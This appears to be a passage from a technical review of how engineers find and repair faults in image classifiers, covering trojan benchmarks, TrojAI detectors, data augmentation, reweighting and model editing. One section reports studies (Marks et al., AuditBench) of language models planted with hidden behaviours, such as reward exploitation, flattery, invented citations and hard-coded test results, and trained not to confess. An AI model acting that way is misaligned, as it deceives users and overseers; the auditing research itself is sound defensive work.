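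Half of the patch and style trojans work on only one source class. For example, the green star makes the network call a wallet an orangutan but should have no effect on other objects. To train the network to make this distinction, the researchers also pasted the star into pictures of other classes without changing their labels.

They then ran nine tools that build or select images without needing a picture that contains the trigger. One was TABOR, a security tool that tries to reconstruct a trojan's trigger. Four were versions of feature visualisation, two aimed at the score of the target class and two at the neurons most strongly linked to it. The others were an ordinary pixel-level patch, two versions of the attack that uses an image generator, and SNAFUE, which searches for natural photographs to paste in.

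A thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one tool, and the tenth saw the images from all of them. For each trojan, people chose which of eight options the images most resembled. The researchers made the wrong options similar to the trigger in colour or meaning, and excluded the answers of anyone who failed an easy extra question.

Guessing would score 12.5%. With the best method, people chose the right trigger 49% of the time. If each of them had either recognised the trigger or guessed evenly among the eight options, the share $k$ who recognised it would satisfy

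$$k+\frac{1-k}{8}=0.49,\qquad k\approx 0.42$$

A score somewhat above the 12.5% expected from even guessing doesn't show that a tool worked, because people don't guess evenly. Casper and colleagues suspect that some of TABOR's images, which look like random noise, happened to resemble the right option more than the wrong ones.

No tool helped people find the four style trojans. If people only guessed on those, the best method's overall average of 49% implies a fairly good average of about 67% on the eight object trojans. A style spreads over the whole picture, so an attack that produces a small patch can hardly show it.

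Among the single tools, SNAFUE, both generator attacks and one visualisation of the target class did best. TABOR and the visualisations built from wave patterns did worst. Visualising inner neurons was less useful than visualising the target class directly. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through many neurons at once, and that looking at several neurons one by one produces many irrelevant features. Combining the images from all nine tools gave the best results, but the margin was not statistically significant.

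They also tried replacing the people with CLIP, which picked the option whose embedding best matched the images. People did better and more consistently, so the cheaper automated method could not replace them.

### Heatmaps against an edge detector

Feature attribution methods, which often present their scores as a heatmap over the picture, are among the most widely studied explanation tools. Casper and colleagues tested 16 of them separately and gave them access to pictures containing the trigger, an advantage the nine synthesis tools didn't have. The test covered only the patch trojans, in a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and used 100 pictures.

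For each picture they knew exactly which pixels the patch covered. They wrote this as a mask $m$, with 1 for pixels in the patch and 0 elsewhere, and measured how well it matched the attribution scores $a$ by the correlation

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

Most of the 16 heatmap methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector run on the same pictures. An edge detector marks outlines without using the network, so a heatmap that can't beat it may reflect the picture instead of the model. Five methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and only occlusion beat it consistently.

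Occlusion covers one block of the picture at a time and records how far the model's score falls. It is well suited to a compact square trigger, because one block can hide most of it. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of features. No people took part in this test either. A heatmap that marked only a corner of the smiley would have a low correlation, but an engineer might still notice the smiley.

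Adebayo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained models to rely on a planted cue, then tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone who didn't know what to look for. Attribution, concept scores and rankings of influential training examples were all ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution also sometimes pointed to a spurious cue that the model didn't use, so an engineer acting on it would spend time repairing a fault that doesn't exist.

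### The 2024 competition

The organisers of the benchmark then offered a prize for a better tool. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, an entry had to supply ten images or captions for each of the 12 trojans and beat the 49% score in a new survey of 100 people. The organisers offered another prize for naming four other trojans that they had planted in secret.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yun's team set a new record. The team modified the version of the attack that fine-tunes the generator, and repeated the training several times to keep the best patches. For natural features, it also looked at which classes the trojaned network confused with the target class, since planting a trojan can disrupt how the network classifies things that resemble the trigger.

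The runner-up, FEUD, worked in three steps. It optimised a patch, had a model describe the patch in words, and had a diffusion model redraw the patch to fit the description. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, give its score for each trojan:

| Kind | Share of people who chose the right trigger with FEUD | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
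| Style | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |
| Natural feature | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, doughnut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |

The second-best entry averaged about 45% overall, below the previous record. On the style trojans, people scored exactly at chance.

The 3% result for the apple is far below the 12.5% that guessing would give. FEUD described that trigger as someone holding a blue and green object, and the redrawn images evidently led people to a wrong option, which in practice is worse than having no tool. The redrawing step may make this more likely, since it turns a vague patch into a realistic picture of whatever the description mentions. For this reason, Tagade and Rumbelow, who came fourth, made only weak assumptions about natural images, but their pictures were harder to recognise.

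#### Naming the secret trojans

The secret trojans were natural features, and entrants had to name them without a list of options. A spoon made the network output "lawn mower", a carrot "drum", a chair "coho salmon" and a potted plant "punching bag". Yun's team and Angus Nicolson named all four. Moore's team, which made FEUD, guessed a basket instead of a carrot, and Tagade and Rumbelow guessed a Christmas tree instead of a potted plant. Nguyen, using SNAFUE, found only the spoon.

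Nicolson's method starts from words. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, train a linear layer $h$ that converts CLIP's embeddings into the activations of the network under test. Any phrase $c$ then becomes a direction in that network, and the method scores how strongly it pushes towards class $k$:

$$S_{c,k}=\nabla f_k\cdot h\big(\mathrm{CLIP}(c)\big)$$

Here $\nabla f_k$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations just before the last layer. That layer is linear, so the gradient is the same for every picture. Once $h$ is trained, a person can test a new idea by typing it. In the survey of ordinary people, the method's captions came third.

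Both successful methods can compare the trojaned network with a clean one. Engineers usually can't do this, because a model that picked up a fault by accident has no clean copy. The automatic version of TextCAVs ranks concepts by how much more the trojaned network responds to them than an ordinary ResNet-50 does, which removes most of the sensible associations.

Nicolson and colleagues planted a bias in a chest X-ray model by removing from its training data every patient who had a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) but no tube, pacemaker or similar device, so that the devices became a cue for the disease. Of the 50 sentences that the biased model associated most strongly with atelectasis, 44 mentioned such devices, and only 4% described the disease. An engineer could notice this without a normal model for comparison, although the normal model also had 13 device sentences in its top 50. Testing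 only on pictures with the same bias could easily have missed the problem, because the biased model scored 0.81 for atelectasis on those pictures, compared with 0.68 on the ordinary test set (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The researchers read the sentences themselves and knew what they had planted, so the test doesn't show whether a radiologist would spot the bias.

### What twelve trojans can prove

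Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the trojans in their benchmark may be much easier to find than accidental faults, because trojans are unusually strong associations. Even the weakest of the secret trojans, the chair, worked 17.6% of the time. The classifier that Wiles and colleagues tested mistook flies on flowers for bees 0.72% of the time, about one twenty-fourth as often.

Multiple choice is also easier than open search. A person who sees orange and white stripes can pick the clownfish from eight options, while an engineer without options has to think of it. The secret trojans partly address this concern, since two teams named all four without options. But those teams were specialists who knew that there were exactly four triggers and that each was an everyday object.

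The surveys covered only twelve trojans, four of each kind. If FEUD's images of the apple had worked as well as its images of the fork, its average would have risen from 45% to about 52%, enough to pass the old record. Differences of a few points between tools therefore mean little, however many people answer the survey. The surveys also compared the tools only with one another and with guessing, not with engineers who spent the same time on ordinary testing.

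The competition report replies that not every bug resembles a trojan, but that planted ones offer a "basic sanity check". That modest claim is reasonable, because a tool that can't lead people to a smiley emoji trigger that works 96% of the time is a poor choice for finding subtler faults of the same sort. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the faults that engineers worry about are harder to detect and engineers don't know in advance whether any exist. Casper and colleagues say it's unclear how strongly even a poor score counts against a tool.

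### Trials without a planted fault

Other researchers have studied people working with a model's real faults. Singla and colleagues ran two studies of Barlow, their tool for finding visual features associated with a model's mistakes.

In one study, 312 crowd workers described 1,200 visualisations of features in words, giving 5,971 answers. For more than 800 of the features, the average ratings for ease of description and for confidence were both above the middle of the scale. Workers found the heatmaps most useful in 43% of answers, the feature attacks in 18% and both together in 32%. These figures measure how the workers felt about their descriptions, and a worker could find a feature easy to describe, feel confident and still be wrong.

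In the other study, 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each spent an hour with Barlow. They imagined that their team was about to deploy a robust ResNet-50 and looked at two groups of its mistakes. Singla and colleagues chose the first group from cases that crowd workers had found easy, and the second at random. All 14 could describe the features for at least one group, and ten could do so for both. The other four had trouble with features that mixed two things, such as sky and wires, or couldn't see how a feature's appearance related to its strength.

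One practitioner thought the "seat belt" feature was really detecting hair. When Singla and colleagues asked the practitioners what they would do next, the most popular answer was to collect more data. Overall, they were enthusiastic about the tool.

Singla and colleagues measured only participants' understanding and opinions. Nobody repaired a model, no comparison group worked without Barlow, and there was no known answer to check the remark about hair against. The participants had volunteered through machine learning and computer vision mailing lists, so they may have been unusually interested in such tools.

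Johnson and colleagues came closer to a real test in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They showed 15 people 40 groups of pictures, or slices, found by two slice discovery methods and asked them to describe where an object detector fails. This kind of trial doesn't need a planted fault, because an experimenter can find more pictures that fit a person's description and measure how the detector does on them. The tools gave some benefit over a naive baseline. But a convincing description did not guarantee a real weakness, so people who can describe a slice well, as Barlow's participants could, have not necessarily found a fault.

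### Programs that search for trojans

The largest effort to detect trojans was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. It addressed a narrower question than the benchmark did. Most of its detectors output the probability that a model contained a trojan, which is a reason for an engineer to distrust the model but doesn't show what to look for.

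In their final report, Reese and colleagues describe two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It's fast, but it gets much worse on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that triggers the wrong answer, as a feature-level attack does. It takes far more computing, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's test rounds, particularly as the models grew.

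The programme also gives some evidence on whether weak trojans are harder to find. Reese and colleagues scored detectors by the chance that they rank a trojaned model above a clean one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For models that answer questions about a text, they used trojans that had been too unreliable for the official test, most of which worked far less than half the time. The median detector's score fell by less than 0.05. On large language models, four leading detectors had perfect scores in the official test, but their scores varied widely on 12 models with less reliable trojans, and the worst was no better than guessing. This gives some support to the objection that tests with strong trojans overstate how well the tools work, though the size of the effect depends on the kind of model.

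Clean models also caused false alarms because they often had "natural" trojans, shortcuts learned from ordinary data that an attacker could use like a planted trigger. An engineer looking for accidental faults would want to find these shortcuts, even though the alarms are a nuisance to a security team. Reese and colleagues note that some of the methods could help find and fix such flaws.

One team looked inside a question-answering model with a trojan triggered by the word "playfully". They trained sparse autoencoders on the model, expecting the trigger to activate features that ordinary text didn't. In several layers, the features for triggered and ordinary text did differ more in the trojaned model than in a clean one. But the trojaned model also showed larger differences than the clean one when neither text contained the trigger, so the team couldn't conclude that the autoencoders had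 found the trigger.

Simple linear classifiers trained on a model's activations did much better. When the model had learned to respond straight after the trigger, they recognised an active trojan almost perfectly, with an average best score of 0.998. They scored 0.865 when the response could come at any later point. But training them requires examples that contain the trigger, which somebody searching for an unknown fault doesn't have.

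Reese and colleagues say that no method can yet guarantee the removal of a trojan, and that older detection methods are impractical for today's large language models because the range of possible text inputs is so large. They list tools that produce findings people can interpret among the work still to do.

### Auditing language models with planted behaviours

In language models, researchers plant behaviours instead of triggers. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, four teams investigated a model without knowing that its developers had trained it to exploit flaws in its reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Participants can't repeat a trial like this once they know the answer.

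Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which gave 56 models.

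The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under test and usually had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran every combination of tool and tested model 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
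| Sampling tools that the agent operated itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

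Each rate comes from 896 runs, so chance alone would move it by only a point or two, and the gain from 35.5% to 58.0% is real for these models. The three sampling tools barely helped when the agent had to operate them itself. The agent did better when a second model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results together.

Most of the gain came from the models trained on documents. Text completion with a helper exposed the behaviour in up to 86.6% of runs on these models, presumably because a model trained on documents about its behaviour tends to continue such a document. On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A benchmark with only one way of planting behaviours would have ranked the tools very differently.

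Tools that read or change the model's internal activations were less useful. On the easiest models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession. They still made a large difference in individual cases. For example, ordinary chat found a hidden dislike of AI regulation in one of 16 runs, and a sparse autoencoder raised that to eight, but two of the prompting tools with helpers each reached 15.

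Sheshadri and colleagues describe a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool can produce the right evidence and the investigating agent still fails. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. Agents never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Sometimes the tool distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's transcripts pursued ideas such as self-preservation and often overlooked a bias towards animal welfare. They found it in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 when they used ordinary chat. In other cases the agent had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder's output included features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

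These results come from one small AI investigator, and the gap may narrow as agents improve. Allowing ten guesses per run also makes it easier to succeed, as offering eight options does in a survey. But people may fail in the same ways, and developers won't notice if they only check that a new tool's output contains the right clue.

### Choosing a tool

The methods in this table have different prerequisites, so which ones an engineer can use may matter more than which one scores best on a benchmark.

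| Method | Access to the model | Data needed | Faults it can find | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches from an image generator | Weights | Ordinary pictures and a generator | Objects and textures that push a picture towards a wrong class | Among the best single tools on the trojan benchmark; a modified version set the 2024 record |
| SNAFUE | Weights | A large collection of natural pictures | Natural objects that cause mistakes when pasted in | Among the best on the benchmark; found one of four secret trojans |
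| TextCAVs | Weights | Ordinary pictures and a list of phrases | Named concepts that raise a class's score | Found all four secret trojans, with a clean network available |
| Heatmaps | Weights, or only scores for occlusion | Pictures that show the fault | The part of a picture that mattered | Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector |
| Barlow | Answers, plus a separate robust network | Many labelled pictures | Visual features that go with mistakes | Favourable opinions from 14 practitioners |
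| Slice discovery | Usually only answers | Labelled data containing the failure | Groups with high error rates | Some benefit over a naive baseline, with 15 people |
| AdaVision | Answers | Web photographs and a person's time | Groups that a person can describe | Users' findings held up on new photographs better than Domino's |
| Prompts for an image generator | Answers or scores | A text-to-image model | Conditions that raise the error rate | Some failures recurred on real photographs |
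| Prompts from a helper model | Raw text access to a language model | None | Planted behaviours | Raised an AI investigator's success from 35.5% to 58.0% |

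## Repairing a model by changing its training data

The right repair for a confirmed failure depends on why the model learned it. The table lists the three common causes that Eyuboglu and colleagues identified, along with the merged patterns found using SNAFUE, such as red cars and fiddler crabs.

| Cause | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Few training pictures fit the description | Collect or generate more |
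| Misleading correlation | The feature is common in one class and rare in the others | Rebalance the data, or train the model to ignore the feature |
| Wrong labels | People who check the "mistakes" agree with the model | Correct the labels |
| Merged patterns | The data looks normal, but two classes produce similar activations | Train on examples that force the network to separate them |

A wrong diagnosis leads to a useless repair. For example, the classifier that Vendrow and colleagues tested mainly missed empty plates, so collecting photographs of full plates on lawns would not have helped. Wrong labels are more dangerous, because several of the repairs below give extra weight to the pictures that the model gets wrong, and if those pictures are mislabeled, the extra weight reinforces the wrong answers.

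*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried a repair on a group that did not need one. A CLIP-based classifier judged whether people in CelebA photographs were wearing lipstick. Red hair and yellow hair were both rare in the data, but the classifier did worse than usual only on yellow hair. Adding generated faces with yellow hair raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 percentage points, while adding generated faces with red hair lowered accuracy on red hair by 0.81 points. The drop is at most eight pictures and may be chance, but it suggests that rarity alone is a poor reason to add data.

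### Adding photographs or generated pictures

If the training set lacks a condition, the simplest repair is to add photographs of it. Xu and colleagues warn that retraining a model only on its failures can make it worse on pictures it used to get right, so the original data should stay in the training set. Several groups have used generated pictures for conditions that are too rare or expensive to photograph.

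Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, introduced a method called ALIA, which edits the training pictures:

1. A captioning model describes the pictures, and GPT-4 condenses 200 of the captions into fewer than ten settings, such as a forest in the dark.
2. Stable Diffusion edits the training pictures to match these settings. Each edited picture keeps its original label.
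3. CLIP discards failed edits, such as a bird photograph that now looks more like "a photo of a scene" than "a photo of a bird".
4. A classifier trained on the original data discards every edit on which it is very confident.

For step 4, the method computes the classifier's average confidence in the true class over each class's training pictures. If the classifier is more confident than this average about an edited picture, the edit probably changed too little to be useful when the prediction is right, and has probably turned the animal into another species when it is wrong.

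The second rule could prevent a repair by discarding the pictures it needs. A classifier that judges birds by their background will confidently misclassify a good picture of a water bird in a forest, and the filter would then discard it. Filters that don't depend on the faulty model also discard good pictures. For example, Vendrow and colleagues set their CLIP threshold for recognising an object at a level that a fifth of ImageNet's real validation pictures don't reach.

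Dunlap and colleagues tested ALIA on wildlife camera photographs, in a seven-way classification task with 6,000 training photographs. The test photographs came from two camera sites that were not in the training data.

| Added to the training data | Accuracy at the new sites |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.5% |
| Random rotations, colour changes and similar (RandAugment) | 73.0% |
| About 2,000 real photographs from unseen sites | 74.1% |
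| Pictures generated from text alone | 75.6% |
| Patches cut from one training picture and pasted into another (CutMix) | 77.6% |
| ALIA's edited pictures | 84.9% |

Generated pictures are not generally more useful than real ones. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that ALIA had an advantage, because they took its descriptions of settings from empty photographs of the test sites. CutMix, which uses only the original pictures, also did better than adding real photographs. This suggests the model had not fully used its original data, and a fairer comparison would apply CutMix to the original and new photographs together.

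ALIA's advantage shrank on other data. After finding a bug in their code, Dunlap and colleagues reran their experiments and reported that ordinary augmentation did better than ALIA on a dataset of 200 bird species. Michaeli and Fried (2024), in *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation*, then compared the methods on five full datasets of aircraft, cars, car parts, birds and textures. ALIA scored 0.1 to 1.8 points below the best ordinary augmentation on four and 0.3 points above it on the fifth. Their own method, SaSPA, generates new pictures from the outlines of real ones instead of editing the photographs. It beat the best ordinary augmentation by 0.7 to 3.6 points. They also found that generated pictures should make up a larger share of the training data when real ones are scarce.

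Part of the benefit may come from the photographs in the generator's training data. *A data augmentation perspective on diffusion models and retrieval* found that retrieving similar pictures from that data worked better than generating new ones. An engineer with access to a large photograph collection should therefore search it before generating pictures.

Those experiments measured general accuracy, whereas *SafeFix* targets a diagnosed weakness. It edits training pictures to show the attribute the model handles poorly, then uses a vision-language model to check whether each edit worked and the label still holds. Between 70% and 80% of the edited pictures pass. With 1,000 added faces, accuracy on the lipstick task rose from 90.68% to 91.69% for a ResNet-18 and from 85.07% to 87.65% for a vision transformer.

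In a test on ten ImageNet classes, Xu and colleagues added only 100 pictures, aimed at pink objects and fabric textures, to a training set of 10,400. Accuracy rose from 69.90% to 74.76% on pink objects and from 65.85% to 75.61% on fabric, but these groups were small. The percentages match a rise from 72 to 77 correct answers out of 103 and from 27 to 31 out of 41. Overall accuracy rose from 71.81% to 74.08%, or 59 more correct answers out of 2,600, so most of the gain came from outside the two groups. Xu and colleagues also used the same validation pictures to choose the weak groups and to measure the repair. Some groups look weak partly by chance, and those would tend to improve after any retraining.

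Newer methods change less of each picture or use the model's confusions more directly. Rahat and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation for Image Classification Using Generative AI*, keep the real object and generate only the background, which avoids corrupting the label. *Contrastive Visual Data Augmentation*, which is for models that take both images and text, identifies the features that distinguish a concept from the ones the model confuses it with, then generates pictures that show them. After an update with one example per concept, LLaVA-1.6 scored 5.1 to 12.3 points higher than with the best earlier augmentation, depending on the dataset.

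### Giving rare groups more weight

If the training data contains some counterexamples to a misleading correlation, an engineer can make them count for more. Waterbirds, for example, has 4,795 training pictures:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that used only the background would be right on 95% of these pictures and wrong on all 240 in the two small groups. The simplest correction weights each picture by one divided by the size of its group. Each water bird on land then counts about 62 times as much as each land bird on land.

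Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, goes further and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $P_g$ is the distribution of pictures in group $g$. Suppose the average losses are 0.05 for land birds on land, 0.4 for land birds on water, 0.9 for water birds on land and 0.1 for water birds on water. The ordinary training loss, averaged over all the pictures, is about 0.084. Halving the loss on water birds on land would lower this average by only 0.005, so ordinary training puts little weight on that improvement. The Group DRO loss is 0.9, and the same improvement would halve it.

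A large network can also memorise 56 pictures. The training loss is then close to zero for every group, so the highest group loss no longer provides a useful training signal. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* therefore combined the objective of minimising that loss with unusually strong regularisation, such as heavily penalising large weights or stopping training early.

*Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) reports that a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% without Group DRO and 90.6% with it. Average accuracy was 87.1% without Group DRO and 91.8% with it. The Group DRO figures come from an earlier paper, so the two models were not part of the same experiment.

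### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a much cheaper repair. They train the network in the ordinary way, freeze everything except the last layer, and fit a new last layer on a small set $B$ with equally many pictures from every group:

$$\min_w\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\ell\big(w\cdot\phi(x),\,y\big)+\lambda\|w\|_1$$

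The vector $\phi(x)$ holds the frozen network's 2,048 features for image $x$, and $w$ holds the new weights. The penalty $\|w\|_1$ drives many weights to zero. Since only $w$ changes, the fit is a logistic regression.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The network must therefore have learned to recognise the birds during ordinary training, and its last layer had been giving too much weight to the background. Average accuracy, with the groups weighted by their training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Some loss is natural because, in those proportions, the background is a good clue for 95% of pictures. Li and colleagues list averages that rise after a repair, probably because their test set contains many more of the unusual pairings of bird and background.

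The balanced set came from held-out validation data, which has 133 water birds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra photographs of the rare group. An engineer who has such photographs should compare this repair with simply adding them to the training data.

### Repairs without group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, and last-layer retraining needs one for every image in the balanced set. When a failure is unexpected, nobody has recorded these labels, so the engineer has to get them from failure discovery. Li and colleagues compared two methods that derive the groups from the model's own mistakes.

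Just train twice (JTT) trains a first model, collects the training images it misclassifies, and trains a second model with more weight on those images. Li and colleagues' SCGS method clusters the misclassified images and uses a heatmap to find the region that led to each error. Stable Diffusion then keeps that region and redraws the rest to fit the true label. For example, if the model mislabels dogs on beds as cats, SCGS keeps the beds and generates more images of dogs on them.

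| Method | Source of the groups | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 87.1% | 68.8% | 94.6% | 45.6% |
| Group DRO | People | 91.8% | 90.6% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| JTT | The model's mistakes | 89.9% | 86.4% | 88.1% | 81.5% |
| SCGS | The model's mistakes | 90.6% | 77.9% | 91.5% | 69.6% |
| JTT with SCGS | The model's mistakes | 90.9% | 88.3% | 89.8% | 82.5% |

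The CelebA task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and blond men are rare. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower than Group DRO's on Waterbirds and 4.8 points lower on CelebA, and adding generated pictures recovered some of that difference. Most of the improvement over ordinary training remained. These figures understate the accuracy lost by not knowing the groups, because JTT still used group labels in a validation set to choose its settings.

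MetaShift contains 1,664 pictures of cats and dogs with different furniture. On this dataset, JTT with SCGS reached 78.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 66.0% for Group DRO. With so little data, adding new pictures may help more than reweighting the existing ones. Li and colleagues found that their method helped less when the dataset was already large.

Reweighting cannot help a group with no training examples, such as water birds on land. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) describes a method that works even when no training picture breaks the correlation between object and background. People mark which patches belong to the object in a few hundred pictures, and a second network learns from them to separate objects from backgrounds. The method then fills the gaps that the objects leave and combines objects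 with other backgrounds. *SAGE* (2026) generates both extra pictures of rare groups and a balanced validation set. Generating the validation set is riskier, since a model tuned on generated pictures may score well because of the generator's quirks.

### Marking the regions to ignore

Instead of changing the pictures, an engineer can mark the parts of each one that the model should ignore. An older method, called right for the right reasons, adds a penalty to the training loss:

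$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for relevant ones, so the penalty discourages the model from responding to the marked area. People can draw the masks or adapt them from heatmaps such as those in *Salient ImageNet*.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, point out that the gradient describes the model only at one exact picture. A network can have a small gradient there and still react strongly once a bandage or a watermark changes slightly. Their method, R4, penalises the largest gradient that any small change $\xi$ to the marked area can produce:

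$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|_2$$

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so they tried three approximations: sampling random changes, searching for a bad one as an attacker would, and calculating an upper bound. The table gives worst-group accuracy on skin lesion photographs (where bandages can serve as a shortcut), plant photographs, and handwritten digits with a planted misleading cue.

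| Training method | Skin lesions | Plants | Digits with a planted cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.7% | 52.5% | 22.4% |
| Right for the right reasons | 63.0% | 64.8% | 85.4% |
| Best earlier method | 70.9% | 76.0% | 88.1% |
| R4, random changes | 78.2% | 66.5% | 88.9% |
| R4, attack | 66.7% | 79.2% | 89.5% |
| R4, upper bound | 71.5% | 82.3% | 94.7% |

Masks clearly help, but which version to use is less clear. Random changes worked best on skin lesions but did worse than the best earlier method on plants, where their results had a standard deviation of 29 points between runs. The upper bound beat the earlier methods on all three datasets, though only narrowly on skin lesions. On *Salient ImageNet*, the attack version matched the 99.1% accuracy of ordinary training and raised a score for relying on core regions from 48.5 to 68.5.

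Ghitu and colleagues found that masking only 20% of the training pictures could be enough, and that the accuracy of the masks mattered more than their number. An engineer can therefore mask a sample carefully instead of masking every picture roughly. Masks only mark places in a picture, so they don't help against cues that have no location, such as the compression settings that Stojnić and colleagues studied. The model may also switch to another shortcut that nobody has masked.

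### Training on the attacks

If the training data contains no unusual group to correct, as with merged patterns, the attacks can supply the missing examples. Casper and colleagues tested this on pairs of similar classes, mixing attacked and unaltered pictures of both classes so that the network could not use the presence of a patch as a clue. Accuracy rose by 13 points for alligators and crocodiles with texture-like attacks, the smallest gain, and by 69 points for scuba divers and snorkels with patches, the largest.

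A gain of 69 points is possible only if accuracy started at 31% or lower. Guessing between two classes would give 50%, so a network could gain at least 19 points just by ignoring the patches and guessing. Casper and colleagues trained separately against each kind of attack, and they warn that training on one kind does not guarantee protection against others. They also expect that having to screen the attacks by hand will limit this repair at a larger scale.

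In *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024) automated a similar repair with text prompts. They kept the object from a training picture, had Stable Diffusion redraw its surroundings, and adjusted the numbers that represent the prompt until the classifier's loss rose. On wildlife photographs, this search sometimes raised the loss by adding a second animal, such as an elephant beside a giraffe, which made the label wrong. They fixed this by searching for prompts that made the classifier uncertain instead of wrong.

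The attacks also tended to drift away from realistic conditions. On a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird, training on the generated pictures helped no more than training on pictures from the prompt "nature", and it helped less once Yeo and colleagues added more pictures. They then used a text description or unlabelled photographs to steer the search towards the expected conditions. The guided search mostly produced the missing groups, water birds on land and land birds on water.

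They also tested whether pictures made to fool one network would repair another, on the same wildlife task that Dunlap and colleagues used:

| Pictures added to the training data | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| From a generic prompt | 72.94% | 73.07% |
| Made to fool the ResNet-50 | 83.97% | 72.61% |
| Made to fool the transformer | 83.87% | 77.21% |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that pictures work best on the network they were made to target. That holds for the transformer, but the ResNet-50 gained as much from pictures targeting the transformer as from pictures targeting itself. The guidance used 256 unlabelled photographs from the two test sites, so an engineer needs some idea of where the model will be used. In a separate task, estimating distances in rooms, repeating the whole cycle eight times gave no better result than one round with the same total number of attacks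 and pictures.

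## Editing the model and retesting the repair

An engineer who can name the concept that a model handles wrongly may not need to collect new training data. The engineer can instead change only a small part of the network or switch off one of its features. This can take just minutes, but it may break something that used to work, so the engineer has to retest the model.

### Rewriting one rule

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, wanted an ImageNet classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. A model retrained on photographs of cars on snow may still miss scooters on snow. They instead changed one layer so that it responded to a snowy road as it would to a bare one. The later layers then process the road as usual, whichever vehicle is on it.

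The method, which Bau and colleagues had developed for image generators, treats a layer as a memory. At each position in the picture, the layer takes in a list of numbers, the key $k$, and outputs another list, the value $v$. In a purely linear layer with weights $W$, $v=Wk$. To write a new memory, the engineer needs a photograph and a copy in which snow covers the road. The new key $k^*$ is what the layer takes in for the snowy copy, and the new value $v^*$ is what it outputs for the original. The edit solves

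$$\min_{\Lambda}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\big\|v^*_{ij}-f(k^*_{ij};W')\big\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^{\top}$$

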